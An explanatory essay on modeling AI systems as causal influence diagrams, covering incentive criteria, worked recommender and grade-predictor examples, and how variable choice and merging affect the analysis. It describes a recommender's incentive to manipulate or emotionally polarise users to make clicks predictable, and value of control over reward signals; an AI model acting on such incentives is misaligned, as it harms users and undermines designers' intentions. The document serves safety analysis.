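# Choosing variables and granularity when modeling AI systems as causal influence diagrams

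## Causal influence diagrams and the four incentives read from them

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes represent what a decision-maker observes, what it chooses, what counts as success, and any variables in between, and its arrows represent cause and effect. Decision analysts have used influence diagrams since the 1970s to help people choose well. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead uses them to analyze the incentives of machine learning systems. It takes a system with a known objective, assumes that training has made it good at that objective, and infers from the graph which facts the system has reason to use and which parts of its surroundings it has reason to influence. The analysis requires no knowledge of the system's inner workings, but its conclusions depend on which variables the modeler includes and how the modeler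 draws them.

One of their two main examples is a content recommender, an algorithm that picks a series of posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. Its designers want it to show posts that suit the user's interests, but don't want it to feed the user polarising material until the user's clicks become easy to predict.

### Causal models and interventions

A simplified version of the recommender has three variables: the posts shown ($D$), the user's opinion ($O$) and the clicks ($U$). A structural causal model gives each variable a function that computes its value from its direct causes and its own noise term. Opinion is a function of the posts and its noise term, and clicks are a function of the posts, the opinion and their noise term. The noise terms are independent and represent everything the model leaves out. The graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and must not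 contain cycles.

An intervention, written $do(X=x)$, replaces the function for $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaves every other function unchanged. This differs from learning that $X$ equals $x$. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) illustrates the difference with a sprinkler that runs half the time and a lawn that is healthy in 90% of the cases where the sprinkler runs and 10% of the cases where it does not. Seeing healthy grass raises the probability that the sprinkler is running from 0.5 to 0.9, but laying healthy turf leaves it at 0.5. A soft intervention replaces the function for $X$ with a different function of the same causes.

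The functions also let us combine actual and hypothetical posts in one quantity. Let $O_d$ be the opinion the user would hold after seeing posts $d$. Then $U_{O_d}$ is the number of clicks that the posts the algorithm actually showed would get if the user held opinion $O_d$, so $d$ affects clicks only through opinion. One of the four incentives below uses this quantity.

A causal influence diagram (CID) sorts the nodes of a causal graph into chance nodes, decision nodes and utility nodes. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the decision-maker sees that variable before choosing. A structural causal influence model (SCIM) adds the functions and the noise for every node except the decision, whose function is left unspecified. A policy supplies this function by mapping what the system observes to a choice, perhaps with some randomness. An optimal policy maximizes the expected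 sum of the utility nodes. This section covers only diagrams with one decision. Criteria for several decisions exist, but for a narrower class of graphs.

The full recommender diagram has five nodes. The user's original opinions shape a model of those opinions, and the algorithm observes this model when it picks posts. The posts and the original opinions produce the influenced opinions. The posts and the influenced opinions produce the clicks, which are the utility.

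### Which observations can matter

Influence runs only forward along arrows, but information runs both ways, since wet ground is evidence of rain. The rule for tracing information through a graph is d-separation. It checks every path between two variables, given a set $Z$ of variables whose values are already known. A path can follow arrows in either direction. In a chain $A \to B \to C$ or a fork $A \leftarrow B \to C$, information passes through $B$ unless $B$ is in $Z$. In a collider $A \to B \leftarrow C$, information passes through $B$ only if $B$, or something that $B$ causes, is in $Z$. If every path is blocked at some node, $Z$ d-separates the two variables, and learning the value of one gives no further information about the other.

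In a collider, unlike the other structures, two independent causes become dependent once their shared effect is observed. For example, a burglar and a small earthquake can each set off an alarm, and once the alarm has rung, news of an earthquake makes a burglar less likely. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) take this example from the causality literature in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* and add a chain of their own, in which a program recommends a calorie intake to someone who wears a fitness tracker. Physical activity affects the step count, and the tracker estimates walking distance from the step count alone, so a program that already has the step count gains nothing from the distance estimate.

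The distance estimate is a nonrequisite observation. In general an observation $X$ is nonrequisite if the decision and the other observations d-separate it from every utility node downstream of the decision:

$$X \perp U^D \mid (Pa^D \cup \{D\}) \setminus \{X\}$$

$Pa^D$ is the set of observations, and $U^D$ is the set of utility nodes that the decision can affect. Some optimal policy ignores all nonrequisite observations, so for many purposes one can delete their arrows into the decision, which gives the minimal reduction of the graph. In the tracker example, this removes the arrow from the distance estimate to the calorie recommendation but keeps the arrow from the step count.

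The 2019 paper also gives a way to run the test by hand. The modeler marks the decision and all observations other than $X$, then traces a path from a utility node that the decision can affect. The path starts backwards, against the arrows, and cannot pass through a marked node in that direction. It can turn forwards at any unmarked node, and if it reaches a marked node while going forwards, it turns backwards there. The observation is requisite if such a path can reach $X$.

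### The four incentives

A variable has value of information if the system can achieve strictly higher expected utility by observing it before deciding. Carey's example is a game that awards one point for correctly guessing the flip of a fair coin. Guessing blind earns 0.5 on average and seeing the coin first earns 1, so the value of information is 0.5. The definition covers only variables that the decision does not affect, because an arrow from an effect of the decision back to the decision would create a cycle. The graphical criterion is whether $X$ would be a requisite observation if the diagram had an arrow from $X$ to $D$.

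A variable $X$ has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. A policy responds to $X$ if some intervention on $X$, under some setting of the noise, changes the decision that the policy produces. The intervention comes after the system has settled on its policy, so the system cannot adapt its policy to the intervention. The criterion for a response incentive is a directed path from $X$ to $D$ in the minimal reduction. Designers want a response incentive on a shutdown button but usually not on an applicant's race.

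Value of control asks whether the system could do better if it also got to choose the function that sets $X$:

$$\max_{\pi} E_{\pi}[U] < \max_{\pi, g^X} E_{\pi}[U_{g^X}]$$

Here $g^X$ is any soft intervention on $X$. In the coin game, a player who cannot see the coin but can choose how it lands can set it to heads and guess heads every time, so the value of control is again 0.5. The criterion for positive value of control is a directed path from $X$ to a utility node in the minimal reduction.

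Value of control takes no account of what the system can actually do. As Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, point out, a chess program would always gain from controlling whether its opponent resigns on the spot, even if it had no means of bringing that about. The instrumental control incentive narrows the idea to variables that the decision can reach. Written with all its quantifiers, as the 2020 paper has it, $X$ carries this incentive if for every optimal policy $\pi^*$ there is a situation $pa^D$ that the system can find itself in, and an alternative decision $d$, such that

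$$E_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid pa^D] \neq E_{\pi^*}[U \mid pa^D]$$

In a later plain-language account, Everitt, Fox and colleagues suggest imagining two copies of the system's decision. One copy affects the world only through $X$, and the other affects it in every other way. If the first copy makes a difference to utility, $X$ carries the incentive. The criterion, the simplest of the four, is a directed path from the decision through $X$ to a utility node.

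### Reading the recommender

Applying the criteria to the five-node recommender gives the results below. "Yes" means the graph admits the incentive, and a dash means the definition does not apply to that node. The control results come from Everitt and colleagues, and the information and response results come from applying their criteria by hand.

| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
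|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinions | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Model of opinions | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Influenced opinions | – | no | yes | yes |
| Clicks | – | – | yes | yes |

The model of opinions is requisite because information can flow from it back to the original opinions, then forward to the influenced opinions and on to the clicks. The arrow from model to posts therefore stays, and the minimal reduction is the whole graph. The original opinions also have value of information, because the model of the user may be wrong and observing the opinions themselves would still help. If the system could see the original opinions directly, the model would become nonrequisite, since value of information always depends on what else the system observes.

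All four chance and utility nodes lie upstream of the clicks (trivially, in the case of the clicks themselves), so all four have value of control. Only the influenced opinions and the clicks also lie downstream of the posts, so only they have an instrumental control incentive. The incentive on influenced opinions is the formal version of the designers' worry. Everitt and colleagues suggest, for example, that emotional users may be easier to predict, so a recommender could raise its click rate by showing posts that stir strong emotions.

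### Reading the grade predictor

Their other example is a university that predicts applicants' grades to decide whom to admit. In this hypothetical cohort, race affects which high school a student attends, and the school affects the quality of education, which affects the grade. Gender affects none of these. The predictor observes gender and high school, outputs a predicted grade, and earns utility for accuracy, which depends on the prediction and the true grade.

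| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | no | yes | yes | no |
| Gender | no | no | no | no |
| High school | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Education | yes | no | yes | no |
| Grade | yes | no | yes | no |
| Accuracy | – | – | yes | yes |

The information and response results for race, gender and high school come from the paper, and the rest follow from the same criteria. Gender is nonrequisite, so the minimal reduction removes its arrow into the prediction, along with every route by which gender could matter. A predictor that sees gender could still treat men and women differently, but the objective does not reward it for doing so.

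In the row for race, the pencil test starts at accuracy, traces back through the grade and education to the high school, and stops there because the predictor observes the school. Knowing an applicant's race as well as the school would not improve the prediction. But the path from race through school to prediction remains in the minimal reduction, so the graph admits a response incentive on race. A policy is counterfactually unfair with respect to race if changing an applicant's race, and everything that would change as a result, would change the decision about that applicant. Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies are unfair in this sense if and only if race has a response incentive.

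The proposed remedy is to stop showing the predictor the high school. This removes the directed path from race to the prediction, and with it the response incentive on race. But observing the high school also blocked the path between race and the predictor's utility. Without that observation, race gains value of information, so if it later leaked to the predictor through a correlated input, the predictor could use it to predict more accurately.

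### What a graph admits and what a model has

Each incentive is defined for models, but its criterion applies to graphs. A graph admits an incentive if at least one model with that graph has it, so a particular model can lack an incentive that its graph admits. Three small, made-up models illustrate this. All use the three-node graph in which posts affect opinion and both affect clicks. Let $D=1$ stand for inflammatory posts and $D=0$ for calm ones, and let the user's opinion follow the posts, so $O=D$.

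In the first model, clicks equal $O$. The best choice is to show inflammatory posts ($D=1$), which yields 1. If the user instead had the opinion that calm posts would have produced, clicks would fall to 0, so there is an instrumental control incentive on opinion. In the second model, clicks equal $D$. The best choice is still $D=1$, but swapping the opinion changes nothing, so the incentive is absent. The graph still has an arrow from opinion to clicks because a function may ignore one of its inputs. In the third model, clicks equal $1+2D-O$. Inflammatory posts yield 2 and calm ones 1, so the system still picks $D=1$, but with the opinion that calm posts would have produced, it would get 3. The two sides of the definition, 2 and 3, differ, so the incentive is present even though the change in opinion reduces clicks. The definition covers any difference made through opinion, whether or not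 that difference is why the system acts as it does.

Carey calls all four criteria sound and complete. Soundness means that when a criterion rules out an incentive, no model with that graph has it. Completeness means that when a criterion does not rule out an incentive, some model with that graph has it, so no sharper test could work from the graph alone. To prove completeness for instrumental control, Carey and colleagues take a path from the decision through $X$ to a utility node, let each variable on the path copy the one before it, and set everything else to zero. The proof for value of information is harder because a variable can be correlated with utility without being useful to a decision-maker.

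A "no" is therefore the stronger result, because it holds for any choice of functions as long as no arrow has been wrongly left out of the graph. A "yes" means only that the graph's structure does not rule out the incentive. Whether a given recommender has the incentive depends on how its users behave.

### What the analyst has settled beforehand

The criteria take a finished graph as input, so the modeler must first choose its variables. In the three-node recommender, opinion lies between posts and clicks, so the worry about manipulation is visible. But no node comes before the decision, so no variable can have value of information or a response incentive, and the graph cannot show whether the algorithm benefits from knowing its user. The five-node version can show this because it adds the original opinions and the model of them.

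Each variable in a SCIM also needs a finite set of possible values. An analyst could record opinion as "left or right" or on a thousand-point scale. This choice doesn't affect the graphical criteria, because a graph "admits" an incentive if at least one model with that graph has it, however finely that model divides its variables. But the choice can affect whether a particular model has the incentive. If inflammatory posts make people angrier but move nobody from left to right, a left-or-right opinion variable never changes with the posts and carries no incentive. The model then represents the effect of the anger through the direct arrow from posts to clicks.

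Opinion appears twice in the recommender diagram, before and after the posts, because a single opinion node would be both a cause and an effect of the posts, creating a cycle. The whole series of posts, however, is a single decision node. Everitt and colleagues note that such bundling has a drawback. When one node represents the choice of a whole policy, one can no longer tell which individual decision an incentive belongs to.

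The modeler must also choose which nodes are decisions and which are utilities, and the incentives can depend on that choice even when the causal paths are the same. The 2019 paper compares two universities that both admit students partly by their choice of department, in a setting where women apply more often to competitive departments. One university wants to fit the right number of students into each department. The other covertly wants to skew the sex ratio and uses department as a stand-in for gender. The path from gender through department to admission is the same in both, but only the second university may benefit from knowing an applicant's gender. An outsider may be unable to tell the two universities apart, whereas someone training a machine learning system knows its objective and can change it. For example, rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separately trained user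 model predicts removes the path through users' influenced opinions.

The choice of variables also affects how much can be concluded from the absence of an incentive. Carey and colleagues warn that the lack of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for it, since an incentive on the proxy can lead to the same behaviour. Incentives on variables that the system supposedly cannot observe or influence are still useful to identify, because the diagram is usually an approximation. If the diagram were exact, value of control on a variable the system cannot influence would have no effect on its behaviour. But Everitt and colleagues mention in their 2019 paper that the right sequence of moves can make the Super Mario game environment run arbitrary code, an influence that no ordinary diagram of the game would include. Value of control on a reward signal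 therefore shows where omitting an arrow from the diagram would be harmful.

### Limits that come with the method

The criteria describe optimal policies, so they predict a system's behaviour only as far as it is capable enough to find such policies. Everitt and colleagues also note that the analyst must know the causal relations, even if the system is a perfect optimiser. Causal models in general have this requirement, but it is easier to meet here than in, say, epidemiology, because many of the arrows follow from how the designers built the system and its objective. Everitt, Fox and colleagues argue that it is impossible to infer most types of incentive without a causal model of the world.

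The graph also does not show how strong an incentive is. It does not show whether a recommender would gain more from finding better posts or from changing the reader, which for many practical purposes is what one would most like to know. We have a number for the coin game only because Carey specified the whole model. Causal diagrams also struggle to express causal relations that change over time. If a user switches off the personalised feed halfway through, the graph still shows the causal link that the user has removed.

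## What makes a variable fit for a causal model

The graphical criteria can be applied only after the variables have been chosen, and philosophers of science call the task of choosing them well the problem of variable choice. In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) hold that the modeler chooses the variables and their possible values, and that nature provides no uniquely correct set. The world then determines which equations among those variables correctly predict the results of interventions. A choice of variables is still bad if it leads to equations that are inaccurate, misleading or incomplete about what one would observe or what an intervention would do. Halpern and Hitchcock apply this standard to actual causation, the question of whether one particular event caused another. It also applies to incentives, because incentives are also defined by what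 would happen if a variable took a different value.

### Setting the variable has one effect

Writing $do(X=x)$ assumes that setting $X$ to $x$ has a definite effect on everything downstream. Total cholesterol violates this assumption, in an example that Spirtes and Scheines introduced in 2004 and Casini et al. (2021) restate. It is a deterministic function, such as the sum, of low-density lipoprotein (LDL), which raises the risk of heart disease, and high-density lipoprotein (HDL), which lowers it, so the effect of changing the total depends on how each component changes. The forum post *But where do the variables of my causal model come from* describes a researcher who overlooks the components. Some studies that change cholesterol through diet find that it increases heart disease, and others find the opposite. The contradiction disappears once the researcher separates LDL from HDL.

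Made-up numbers show how this comes about. Let a patient's risk score be $Y = 2L - H$, where $L$ is LDL and $H$ is HDL, and start from $L=100$ and $H=50$. The total is 150 and so is the score. A diet that adds 30 to LDL brings the total to 180 and the score to 210. A diet that adds 30 to HDL also brings the total to 180, but the score drops to 120. Both diets carry out the instruction "set the total to 180". More generally, if $Y = aL + bH$ and the total is $c$, then

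$$Y = bc + (a-b)L$$

so fixing the total fixes the risk only if $a=b$, meaning that the two components have the same effect on the outcome. The theory of causal abstraction generalises this condition.

*Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* points out that the ambiguity remains even in a study with no confounding and no random error, because the problem is using total cholesterol as a cause at all. Many statisticians, epidemiologists and philosophers therefore accept a variable as a cause only if interventions on it are well defined. Whether a variable meets this condition depends on the rest of the model, since total cholesterol would work for an outcome that LDL and HDL affected in the same way. Casini et al. add that ill-defined variables cause errors in algorithms that infer causal graphs from data, and they propose a method for detecting such variables.

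"Engagement", a common name for what recommender systems try to raise, can have the same defect. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that engagement $E$ is the sum of the minutes a user spends reading posts they like ($G$) and the minutes they spend quarrelling in the comments ($Q$). The site earns money from renewed subscriptions, and its utility is $U = 2G - Q$. With the posts the system currently picks, $G=30$ and $Q=10$, so engagement is 40 and utility is 50. If engagement is set to 60, utility rises to 90 if the extra 20 minutes go into reading and falls to 30 if they go into quarrels. Whether the system has an instrumental control incentive on engagement depends on the utility it would get if engagement took the value that other posts would have produced. If that value is 60, this utility is undefined until the modeler specifies how the minutes are split between reading and quarrelling.

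Using the total can also hide an incentive. Suppose the system's only alternative is a set of posts that shifts ten minutes from reading to quarrelling. Engagement stays at 40 while utility falls from 50 to 20. In a model whose only intermediate node is engagement, engagement carries no instrumental control incentive, since both sets of posts produce the same 40 minutes. With separate nodes for $G$ and $Q$, both carry one, because changing only the reading time to its value under the alternative posts would lower utility to 30, and changing only the quarrelling time would lower it to 40.

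If the system earns utility for each minute of use, then $U=E$, and setting engagement to a given value has the same effect on utility however the user spends the time. It is then correct that engagement carries an incentive, but we still don't know whether the system gains from quarrels, which its designers probably wanted to know.

Not everyone accepts that variables need well-defined interventions. *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* grants that body mass index is a coarse proxy for obesity, which is ideally described by a vector of many factors. But it argues that this vector has a well-defined effect on illness, whether or not anyone can measure the factors or specify how to change them. On this view, a patient who happened to take a treatment and recovered would also have recovered if he had chosen to take it or been persuaded to.

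This is a good reply to anyone who insists on a practical procedure for setting the variable. Causal influence diagrams also need to allow variables without one, because value of control applies even to variables the system cannot set. But the reply doesn't justify using a total as a variable. The sum of LDL and HDL still fails the test, although a node that holds both values passes, and the same is true of reading time and quarrelling time.

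### Values that cover every case exactly once

A variable also needs the right set of possible values. In *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, McDonald names two constraints that the interventionist approach to causation presupposes: the values should cover every possibility (exhaustivity), and no two of them should hold at once (exclusivity).

Halpern and Hitchcock give an example of a variable that fails in two ways. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock accurately at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Suppose a modeler records the result in one variable, which equals 1 if Suzy's rock hits and 0 if Billy's does. The variable has no value for the cases where both rocks hit together or neither hits. Because both of its values stand for a hit, the bottle always shatters in the model, so the shattering never depends on Suzy's throw.

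The same mistake can remove an incentive from the model. For example, a hypothetical recommender might show two posts and earn a point if the user clicks on one. If a node records which of the two posts the user clicked, both of its values imply a click, so utility is always 1 and the modeled system has no reason to influence anything. The modeler has to add the value "neither" to represent the system's actual problem.

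Missing values can be harder to spot. Halpern and Hitchcock imagine soldiers who obey every order and, if orders conflict, obey the highest-ranking officer. A major and a sergeant both order them to march. If the only values for each officer are "orders a march" and "gives no order", their orders can never conflict, so the model cannot show that the major's order prevails. It needs a third value for some other order.

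Which values a variable needs depends on the other variables in the model. In another of their examples, a homeowner's front door is stuck and opens only if he gives it a solid push. A two-valued variable, solid push or not, is enough to explain whether the door opens. But if the house also has an alarm that goes off at any push, the variable needs a third value for an ordinary push. A modeler who adds a node to a diagram may therefore have to give existing variables more values.

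The values of one variable sometimes presuppose a value of another. Suppose a model has a variable for whether Jones dies shortly before his 80th birthday or lives on. Both values presuppose that he was born. If the modeler adds a variable for his birth, the first variable has no value for the case in which he was not born, so the model cannot support the odd conclusion that his birth caused his death.

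### Variables that one can set separately

The variables in a causal model need to be separable, because an arrow is supposed to represent what happens when one variable changes and the other mechanisms stay as they are. Suppose Martha says "hello" loudly. She could not have done so without saying "hello", but saying "hello" did not cause her to say it loudly, because the connection is logical. Halpern and Hitchcock conclude that a model should not have separate variables for the two, since someone could then write down an intervention in which Martha says "hello" loudly without saying "hello".

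Violations can be less obvious. In a case philosophers have discussed at length, an engineer throws a switch that sends a train down the left track instead of the right. The tracks rejoin before the station and the train arrives on time. In a model with only a variable for the switch, throwing it did not cause the arrival, because the train arrives either way. A modeler might add one variable for the train being on the left track and another for its being on the right, but these can't vary independently because the train can't be on both. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest variables for whether each track is blocked. Those can vary independently, and they also represent the ways the train could fail to arrive.

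In a causal influence diagram, the rule matters for utility nodes. If "reward" means a number stored in a computer's memory, someone could overwrite that number while the user's clicks stayed the same, so it makes sense to ask about the value of controlling it. If "reward" is only a name for the sum of the clicks, nobody can change it without changing the clicks, and the question is meaningless. The analyst has to decide which meaning the node has.

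Variables that combine different times also fail, usually by producing a cycle. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a careless camper who will go camping in June unless there is a forest fire in May, and whose unattended campfire will start a fire in June. With one variable $F$ for whether there is a fire at some time and $C$ for whether he goes camping, the equations are $C = 1-F$ and $F = C$, which have no solution. Giving $F$ the three values "none", "May" and "June" makes the equations solvable, but they then imply that starting a fire in June would make him go camping at the beginning of the month. Separate variables for May ($F_1$) and June ($F_2$) give $C = 1-F_1$ and $F_2 = C \times (1-F_1)$, which have no cycle and make the right predictions. The recommender diagram has separate nodes for original and influenced opinions for the same reason.

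### Enough variables to show the mechanism

The story of the two rocks also shows how a model can have too few variables. Let $ST$ and $BT$ stand for Suzy's and Billy's throws and $BS$ for the bottle shattering, with $BS = \max(ST, BT)$. Halpern and Hitchcock use a definition of actual causation that Halpern developed with Judea Pearl. Roughly, one event causes another if the second depends on the first under some contingency. The shattering depends on Suzy's throw if Billy does not throw, and on Billy's throw if Suzy does not, so the model implies that both throws caused it. That would be reasonable if both rocks had hit the bottle together, but the model cannot distinguish this from the case in which Suzy's rock hit first.

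Two more variables, $SH$ and $BH$, record whether each rock hits the intact bottle:

$$SH = ST, \quad BH = \min(BT, 1-SH), \quad BS = \max(SH, BH)$$

Suzy's throw is still a cause. For Billy's throw to be a cause, the definition requires the bottle to shatter when he throws and Suzy doesn't, even if we hold variables on the path at their actual values. Billy's rock did not actually hit the bottle, so $BH$ was 0. If we hold $BH$ at 0 and Suzy does not throw, the bottle stays whole, so Billy's throw is not a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock conclude that a model can distinguish two candidate causes only if it has a variable whose value depends on which of them caused the outcome. In a murder trial, for example, this might be the side from which the bullet entered.

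To decide when to stop adding variables, Halpern and Hitchcock propose looking at a sequence of ever larger models and accepting one once further additions no longer change the verdict. They suspect that new variables change a verdict only if they alter the arrangement of paths, as $SH$ and $BH$ did by adding a path from Suzy's throw through both of them to the bottle.

Halpern (2018), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, shows that repeatedly adding variables to a model can make an event alternate infinitely often between being a cause and not being one, even if each addition preserves all the relations among the old variables. This requires the new variables to take abnormal values. If the definition of causation considers only situations at least as normal as the actual one, an extra variable can turn a cause into a non-cause, but no later addition can turn it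 back.

Halpern also tests for a missing variable by looking for a second story that fits the same equations but calls for a different judgment about causation. For example, an assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee, and a bodyguard, unaware of this, adds an antidote. The victim survives. The equations have the same form as those for a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match would have started. When both occur, it seems right to call each a cause of the fire, but few people would say that the antidote caused the survival. Adding a variable to the model distinguishes the two cases.

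Adding a node "attention" on the arrow from posts to clicks does not change which of the existing nodes meet the criterion for an instrumental control incentive. That criterion depends only on directed paths, and the new node keeps every directed path among the existing nodes and adds none.

### How much detail is worth keeping

A more detailed variable may pass all these tests and still be pointless. Kinney and Lombrozo, in *Building Compressed Causal Models of the World*, propose a measure of what a modeler gives up by using less detail. They build on two notions from the philosopher James Woodward. Proportionality concerns how finely to divide a variable. If a pigeon has learned to peck at all red targets and no others, "red or not red" contains everything relevant, and distinguishing scarlet from other reds adds nothing. Stability concerns which background variables to include. A gene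 that leads to dyslexia keeps children from learning to read only where schools fail to treat dyslexia, so a claim that omits schooling is unstable. Kinney and Lombrozo measure both with one quantity, the information about an effect $E$ that is lost in going from detailed causes $C$ to a coarser version $\bar{C}$:

$$I(C;E) - I(\bar{C};E), \quad \text{where} \quad I(C;E) = \sum_{c} q(c) \sum_{e} p(e \mid do(c)) \log_2 \frac{p(e \mid do(c))}{p(e)}$$

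Here $q$ is a probability distribution over the possible interventions, which the experiments take to be uniform.

In one scenario, participants read about an invented insect, the Bricofly. In warm, dry tanks, 70% of the larvae develop blue wings, and in cold tanks 1% do, whether humid or dry. The percentage for warm, humid tanks varies between participants. If it is also 70%, a model that ignores humidity loses no information. If it is 85%, the average for warm tanks is 77.5% and the model loses about 0.01 bits. If it is 98%, the model loses 0.06 bits.

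In the first experiment, 450 people rated how good it would be to include claims in a summary of the data. The short claim was that a warm tank causes blue wings, and the detailed claims also mentioned humidity. In the second experiment, 483 people rated the short claim before seeing the detailed ones, so that it would not look redundant beside them. The table gives the share of participants who rated the short claim above the better of the two detailed claims.

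| Experiment | Information lost (bits) | Preferred the short claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 36% |
| 1 | 0.01 | 21% |
| 1 | 0.06 | 10% |
| 2 | 0 | 39% |
| 2 | 0.04 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 2% |

On average, participants rated the short claim higher than the better detailed claim when the loss was zero, about the same at a loss of 0.01, and lower at all larger losses. Whether the short claim came from coarsening a variable or leaving out a background condition made no significant difference. But even at zero loss, well under half of the participants strictly preferred the short claim.

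The third experiment (458 participants) tested a rival explanation, that people prefer the claim whose cause makes the biggest difference to the probability of the effect. Kinney and Lombrozo compared three sets of data. Two had the same information loss but differed on the rival measure, and participants preferred the short claim in both. The third matched one of these on the rival measure but had a higher information loss, and participants preferred the detailed claim.

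In the fourth experiment, participants had to decide which headache medicines to stock in a pharmacy. Some of the medicines contained one of two types of an ingredient called Reptol. Type 2 worked for 70% of patients and type 1 for 85% or 98%. Some participants were told to stock any medicine that worked for at least 50% of patients, which made the type irrelevant. For the others the threshold was 80%, so they needed to know the type. With the lower threshold, participants rated "Reptol reduces headaches" about as highly as the claim about type 1. With the higher threshold they preferred the claim about type 1, and more strongly when it carried more information.

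Kinney and Lombrozo call the relevant quantity the value of lost information, which is the drop in the expected utility of the best decision when the decision-maker sees the coarser variable instead of the detailed one. It is closely related to the value of information in a causal influence diagram. If the decision-maker's only aim is to predict the effect, and a suitable scoring rule is used, it equals the information loss. This experiment provides weaker evidence than the earlier ones because Kinney and Lombrozo excluded more people than they kept. They excluded 408 for failing comprehension checks and 26 because of an experimenter error, leaving 372. They report similar patterns with everyone included.

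The last experiment removed communication from the task. In a role-playing game, 202 participants could buy one of two note cards about the strength of healing plants. One card said only that mushrooms are stronger than flowers, and the other ranked all five plants. Participants bought the detailed card less often when it cost more and more often when the plants within each group differed more in strength. A second version reproduced the effect of cost but not the effect of information loss. The participants in all five experiments were Americans recruited online who spent a few minutes on simple scenarios. Kinney and Lombrozo leave open whether scientists make the same trade-off.

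An analyst of AI systems can judge how much detail a variable needs by the decision it serves. If any shift in users' opinions would stop the release of a recommender, a variable with the values "shifted" and "not shifted" is detailed enough. If only large shifts matter, the variable also has to distinguish sizes of shift. But the recommender's own decisions may benefit from distinctions that the analyst's decision doesn't need. A user's mood, for example, might be irrelevant to the release decision but help the system time its posts. An analyst who wants to predict the system's behaviour therefore has to compute the loss from omitting such variables for the system's decisions too.

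### What the choice of variables leaves open

More than one set of variables can meet all these standards. Spirtes showed that two different sets of variables, each translatable into the other, can describe the same causal system equally well. *Green and grue causal variables* extends this result to linear models in general and examines how far the possibility of intervening, or a preference for simpler systems, can help to choose between the sets.

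The same system can have different causal graphs depending on which variables describe it. Suppose $X$ is a user's opinion yesterday and $Y = X + N$ is the opinion today, where $N$ is independent noise. The graph has an arrow from $X$ to $Y$. If the variables are instead $X$ and the change $C = Y - X$, the arrow disappears, because $C$ is just the noise. One could imagine persuading the user to adopt a particular opinion or shifting the opinion by a particular amount, so the possibility of intervening does not determine which description to use, but a preference for simplicity favours the second. If a recommender's posts can move the user, and its utility depends on today's opinion, the instrumental control incentive is on today's opinion in the first diagram and on the change in the second.

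*A Model Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice* justifies choices of variables by the limits of available measurements, data and modeling techniques, which it calls the "tyranny of availability". This is a fair explanation of why so many recommender models include clicks. But a variable can be easy to record and still ambiguous to set, as total cholesterol is.

Researchers who develop causal influence diagrams wrote an introduction to causal models, and in an online discussion of it, a reader asked one of them how much of a causal model is objective. The reader objected that something has to divide the world into parts before anyone can speak of causes, and that an AI might not divide it as humans do. The researcher replied that the variables are a frame of reference. Each has a well-defined way to measure it and a well-defined way to set it, and once these are fixed, anyone who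 runs the same experiment will get the same distribution of results.

The reader answered with an example. A sensor is supposed to turn on a lawn's sprinklers whenever there is a violet cube on the grass. Someone puts down a cube, returns a week later and finds the grass dead. The cube was covered in a fine mixture of red and blue paint, which looked violet to the human eye but did not register as violet on the sensor. The researcher agreed that causality depends on the frame, and said that the person and the sensor measured different variables. He thought careful testing usually resolves such mismatches, though they might become a problem with a superintelligent system. He also thought natural language has the same problem of reference.

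The researcher's claim is sound but conditional, and it matches Halpern and Hitchcock's distinction between chosen variables and objective equations. The cholesterol example shows that the condition is demanding, because a variable can be measured well even when there is no single way to set it. The reader's example shows that two parties can use one word for two variables without noticing, and that nothing in the formalism would reveal the difference. It doesn't show that all frames are equally good, since testing the sensor on painted cubes would have exposed the mismatch.

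Some philosophers have tried to remove the dependence on a frame by counting $X$ as a cause of $Y$ if it is one in at least one set of variables. Parkkinen (2022), in *Variable relativity of causation is good*, concludes that interventionists should not do this. A similar rule for incentives would be of little use because it would not help an analyst decide which diagram to draw. In the sprinkler case, the analyst can instead draw one node for the colour that people see and another for the sensor's reading, and connect the sprinklers to the reading.

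## Merging and splitting variables

Merging two variables replaces their separate nodes with one node that records both values, such as LDL and HDL. A modeler can hardly avoid merging when a user has thousands of measurable traits. The merged node keeps every value, but the graph no longer shows which of the original variables an arrow starts from or ends at. The graphical criteria for incentives depend only on the arrows, so merging can change their results.

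### What a merge does to a diagram

Merging a set of nodes $T$ replaces them with a single node $t$, whose value is the list of their values. Under the rule in *Invariance of Clustering Operations in Causal Effect Identification* (Nykänen, Tabell and colleagues, 2026), an outside node points to $t$ if it pointed to at least one member of $T$, $t$ points to an outside node if at least one member did, and arrows between members are removed. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) combines arrows in the same way as a step from a detailed causal model to a coarser one.

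The function for $t$ computes the members in causal order, and its noise term is the list of the members' noise terms, which remains independent of all other noise. The merged model is still a structural causal influence model. Setting $t$ means setting all its members at once, which *From Local to Cluster* (2026) contrasts with setting a single aggregated quantity.

Splitting a variable into parts takes more knowledge than merging, because the modeler has to decide which part each old arrow belongs to and how the parts affect one another. The merged graph doesn't contain this information.

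### When a merge is legal

A merge of chance nodes is legal in a causal influence diagram if it creates no cycle and does not join a node that the decision-maker observes to one that it doesn't. (Decisions and utilities stay out of it here, because a decision has no function of its own and a utility node has to hold a number.)

Merging a group of variables into a single node $t$ creates a cycle exactly when the original graph has a directed path from one member of the group to another through at least one outside node. Any new cycle must pass through $t$, leave the group and return, so it comes from such a path. Conversely, any such path becomes a cycle once its two ends merge.

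Merging a user's opinions before and after a recommendation into one node creates a cycle, because a path runs from the original opinions through the model of the user and the posts to the influenced opinions. Adding the model to the merged node doesn't remove the cycle, since the path still passes through the posts, which are outside the node. If the algorithm had no information about the user, no path would lead from the original opinions to the posts, and the merge would not create a cycle.

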